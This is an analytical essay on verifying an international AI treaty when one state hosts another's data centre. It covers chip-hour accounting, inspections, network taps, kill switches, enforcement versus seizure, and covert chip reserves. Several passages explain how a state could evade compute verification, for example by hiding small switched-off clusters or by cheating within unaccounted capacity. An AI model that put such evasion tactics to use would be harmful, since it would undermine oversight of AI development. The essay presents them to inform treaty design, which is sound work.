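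That last step is very demanding when the training limit is low. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100 chips would take two years, or about 280,000 chip-hours, to reach 10²⁴ operations. The 60,000 chips at A's site in B can supply about 43 million chip-hours a month. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, a forbidden run would use just 0.65% of that supply. If A accounted for 95% of its chip-hours, the other 5% would still be enough for seven forbidden runs a month. A treaty with a limit a hundred times higher would be far easier to check, because a run of that size would use nearly two-thirds of the site's monthly chip-hours.

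### The view from the gate

Every rack at A's site arrived through B's customs and along B's roads, so B could count the racks without asking A. B could also watch for removals, and a 1.36-tonne rack is hard to remove unnoticed.

Governments usually have to negotiate for this kind of access. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles. Inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories continuously, weigh the vehicles that left and X-ray some of them, but couldn't enter the factories. B would have a similar view by being the host, and A couldn't end it by expelling inspectors, as it could if the compute were at home.

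If B's grid supplied the site, B could also meter the site's power use. A meter accurate to 1% might miss the loss of eight racks, or about 600 chips, but guards at the gate would probably notice the racks leaving.

B therefore learns from hosting where A's exposed chips are and roughly how many there are. It doesn't learn how many chips A has elsewhere, and it learns almost nothing about what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify a chip's work from its power use if a state was trying to deceive the verifier. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues more broadly that even a model's total training operations, or the split between training and everyday use, would reveal little about compliance, so verifiers need evidence about individual jobs.

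B's control of the cables would help a little. One of the methods that Scher and Thiergart find most promising is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection is enough to send answers to users but not for the constant updates that training across many groups requires. B could limit the data rate on the cables leaving the site, which would stop the site from joining a training run with A's other data centres. But 60,000 chips can train a large model on their own, so to prevent that, someone would have to go inside and divide them into small groups.

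*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to check the data entering and leaving a cluster. Devices on every wire would compute hashes, short codes that change if the data changes but don't reveal what it contains. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash, and the owner would send it to a facility that checks it without disclosing it to the auditor. This is meant to make it infeasible to sneak the results of undeclared work out through the wires. B could insist on these devices where the cables leave the site, and its guards could search people for storage drives.

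The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many records the auditor checks and how many contain traces of the cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the auditor examines 1% of records at random and recognises every false one. The auditor would have about a 95% chance of discovering a forbidden run that left traces in 300 records, but only about a 40% chance if it left traces in 50.

### Why the owner might lock the door

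A would probably allow inspectors less access in B than at home. At home, A's security service could escort a few foreign inspectors and send them away afterwards, whereas in B, B's police and intelligence agencies would be outside the fence all year. An inspection could also help B plan a raid, because an inspector might learn where A keeps its encryption hardware, how many guards work at night and how quickly the staff could destroy the chips.

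The draft agreement gives A a possible excuse to limit foreign inspectors' physical access. Its technical body could allow inspectors less access to sensitive facilities and use more automated checks there instead. Scher and colleagues had military and intelligence data centres in mind, but A could argue that any site a rival could seize is sensitive.

Losing access for physical inspections would remove the main substitute for immature verification technology. Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they surveyed need years of further research, and they rely on inspections to make up for some of the missing tools. Cross-hosting could make owners most reluctant to grant access during the years when verification most depended on it.

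Better equipment might let A allow more checking while revealing less. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. Network taps would collect the evidence, and computers with no outside connection would evaluate it. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Price is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than trust. A would need to be confident that B wasn't using the taps to spy, and B would need evidence that A hadn't bypassed them with another cable.

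Inspectors from third countries or an international body would need two governments to cooperate. B could delay their visas or hold their instruments at customs, A could refuse to let them into the facility, and each could then blame the other.

The MIRI draft doesn't resolve this because most of its rules assume that the same state owns and hosts the chips. For a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, the host country must grant access within 24 hours. But B couldn't open A's locked doors without appearing to raid the site. The inspected party, which here could be either A or B, must also approve the inspectors. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year on each party's territory, so visits to A's site would count toward B's limit. Each government is also responsible for training runs within its jurisdiction, so A's company could put B in breach by cheating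 there. A cross-hosting treaty would have to make the owner state responsible for how the chips are used and the host state responsible for the inspectors' safe passage.

Military guards would make verification harder. If A's soldiers protected the site, A would have another reason to keep inspectors away, because it would want to hide the soldiers' weapons, radios and routines. If B's soldiers protected it, A would have to treat them as a possible raiding party. Employees might also find it harder to report violations, since military secrecy laws could make reporting a crime. Scher and colleagues want legal protection and asylum for whistleblowers partly because foreign intelligence services may be unable to see what happens inside military facilities.

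### When enforcement looks like seizure

Verification is useful only if someone can act on the result. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would require a departing government to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger AI clusters. They mention that parties worried about withdrawals could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it. They left this out of the draft agreement, preferring minimal methods of deterrence.

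It is easy to see the attraction. B could shut down a site on its own territory much more easily than one in A's capital. But the threat that protects the site from seizure can also protect A when it cheats:

1. B leaves A's site alone because it expects A to retaliate if B takes control of it.
2. If A breaks the treaty at that site, B may have to send in police and remove A's engineers to stop the work.
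3. A's government can't reliably distinguish this from a seizure, or can claim that it can't.
4. A will therefore probably retaliate against enforcement too.
5. If B fears retaliation enough to refrain from seizure, it will also hesitate to enforce the treaty.

Suppose B has a site in A worth 100 to B, and A will certainly seize it if B closes A's site in B. B will then tolerate any violation that harms it by less than 100. If A had only a 20% chance of retaliating against a lawful closure, B would act against any violation that harmed it by more than 20. The treaty therefore works best if A is very likely to retaliate against theft and very unlikely to retaliate against enforcement, which requires both governments to be able to tell the two apart.

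Plan A avoids the conflict for the gravest breaches, because losing the data centres is the agreed penalty, but not for smaller breaches that nobody wants to punish by destroying both countries' new compute.

Scher and colleagues try to solve the problem by having the parties to their draft agreement promise not to retaliate against measured "Protective Actions". These can include sabotage, military strikes and the seizure of chips, and are permitted against anyone who is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The government taking action must have credible evidence and publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop.

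This promise would probably be weak between two states, A and B, that host each other's compute. The government that acts decides for itself whether its evidence is credible. An Executive Council reviews the decision afterwards, but it initially consists of the United States and China and needs consensus, so it could hardly condemn either of them. If B seized A's site, A could retaliate under the same clause by announcing that it had found credible evidence against B's site and seizing that, and both governments would claim to be upholding the treaty.

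A neutral finding before anyone acts would help, but the draft's procedure is neither neutral nor fast. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. The accused government also has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, while A's 60,000 chips could reach the draft's training limit in under five hours. A finding could therefore stop a pattern of violations, but it would come too late to stop a single quick one.

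The standing panel of engineers that could rule on a faulty sensor would be faster and more neutral, especially if its members came from other countries and didn't have to decide whether A had cheated. Under the draft, owners must switch off chips they can't show to be compliant, which suggests that the panel could decide only whether the monitoring still works, an easier question. If A had disabled the taps, the panel could order the chips off without accusing A of training anything. If A was innocent, it could restart the chips by repairing the taps.

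B could also shut the site down without taking control of it. A's staff would stay inside with the racks and encryption keys, and inspectors would confirm that the chips were off. A could then see for itself that B hadn't taken anything. B would gain no usable compute, so it would have less reason to invent a violation.

B might still want to hurt A, and a long closure would cost A almost as much as a seizure. The treaty could limit each closure to two weeks unless the panel renewed it. The site earns nearly $200 million a month, so an unjustified closure would then cost A less than $100 million.

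Stopping the chips by remote command would be the least alarming method, since nobody would enter the building. Plan A's kill switches would allow this, though Astral Codex Ten reports that the first ones might be cruder than the cryptographic controls planned for later. The site in B would then mainly be a backup in case A had disabled the switch.

These remedies would work best in a fixed order, starting with a remote halt, then a panel's finding within days, and police only if A defied the finding. If B sent in police without trying the earlier steps, A could be fairly confident that B was seizing the compute.

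### Why a law-abiding state might hide chips

Even a government that never intended to break the treaty could have a reason to keep a covert reserve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A needs 60 units of compute for essential services, such as hospitals and air defence. It has 50 units at home and 40 in B. If B seized the 40, A would be 10 units short. Another 20 units hidden at home would more than cover the shortfall.

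The threat of seizure would then be much weaker than it looked. Suppose each of the 60 essential units is worth 10 to A and each ordinary unit beyond them is worth 1. Without a reserve, A would lose 30 ordinary units and 10 essential ones in a seizure, worth 130 in total. With the reserve, A would lose 40 ordinary units, worth 40. The hidden chips would remove more than two-thirds of the loss meant to restrain A, even though B could still see all 40 units on its territory.

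If A kept all 90 declared units at home, it could run its essential services without a reserve. Cross-hosting makes the hidden chips useful as insurance. This harms verification because if B found the chips, A would say they were for hospitals, which might be true, and B couldn't easily tell whether A was insuring itself or preparing a secret training run.

If B suspected that A had hidden 20 units, it could insist that A move another 20 abroad. If B were right, A would then have 30 declared units at home and 20 hidden ones, and a seizure would again leave it 10 short. But if A had hidden nothing, a seizure would leave it 30 short, so it would probably refuse the demand or start hiding chips.

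It might be safer to let A openly keep the full 60 units at home and expose only 30. A would then lose just 30 in a seizure, but B would know how much A stood to lose, and A would have less reason to hide anything. B could also make chips harder to hide. If A replaced its hardware in B every four years, about 15,000 used chips would leave the site each year, and any that went missing could end up in a hidden reserve. B could count them at the gate and check that inspectors had certified their destruction. B could not do this with the chips that A retired at home.

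### How well governments could find hidden chips

How much a state could rely on a covert reserve depends on the size of the clusters it has to hide. The table gives rough estimates by Scher and colleagues. The last column shows how long a cluster would take to reach the draft's prohibited training limit.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | How hard it is to find | When authorities might register it | Time to reach the limit |
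|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Difficult | Year 2 | 2 years |

The last row conflicts with the draft itself, which gives governments only 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents.

A reserve for essential services would be harder to find than a secret training project of the same size. It wouldn't need all its chips in one place, because many small clusters can answer users' requests separately. If each unit in the example were 10,000 H100-equivalents, A could divide its hidden 20 units among 200 sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each, a size that Scher and colleagues are unsure could be detected. A could also leave the chips switched off until a crisis. While off, they would give off no heat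 and use no power, so satellites and electricity records would be little help. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, searches and whistleblowers.

The forecasters behind Plan A are fairly optimistic and expect governments to find all but 1.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that a project using the missing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If A could hide only 1.5% of its chips in the example, its reserve would be about 1.4 units. A seizure would still leave it more than eight units short, so the covert reserve would be a minor problem.

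Estimates of chip smuggling are a reason for more caution. Epoch AI found evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025, about a quarter as much compute as China had obtained legally or made itself. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, which is about 3% of the world's AI compute but, by a rough calculation from the same figures, about 35% of China's. At Epoch AI's upper estimate, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's compute. By comparison, the 20 units that A hid in the example were 18% of its total.

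Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, which could order their owners to register them. Governments conducting a joint search would also have factory records and inspection powers that Epoch AI lacks, so their count should be considerably better. But the United States would still have to decide whether China had declared all the chips it found, and a small error in the world total could be a large share of China's reserve. If governments missed 1.5% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide, all of them in China, then China would have about 260,000 hidden H100-equivalents, nearly a tenth of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese users can access.

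Hidden chips could also become more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years, and a cluster that small would be much harder to find. The draft would restrict research on more efficient training methods partly for this reason, but inspectors would then have to monitor researchers as well as chips.
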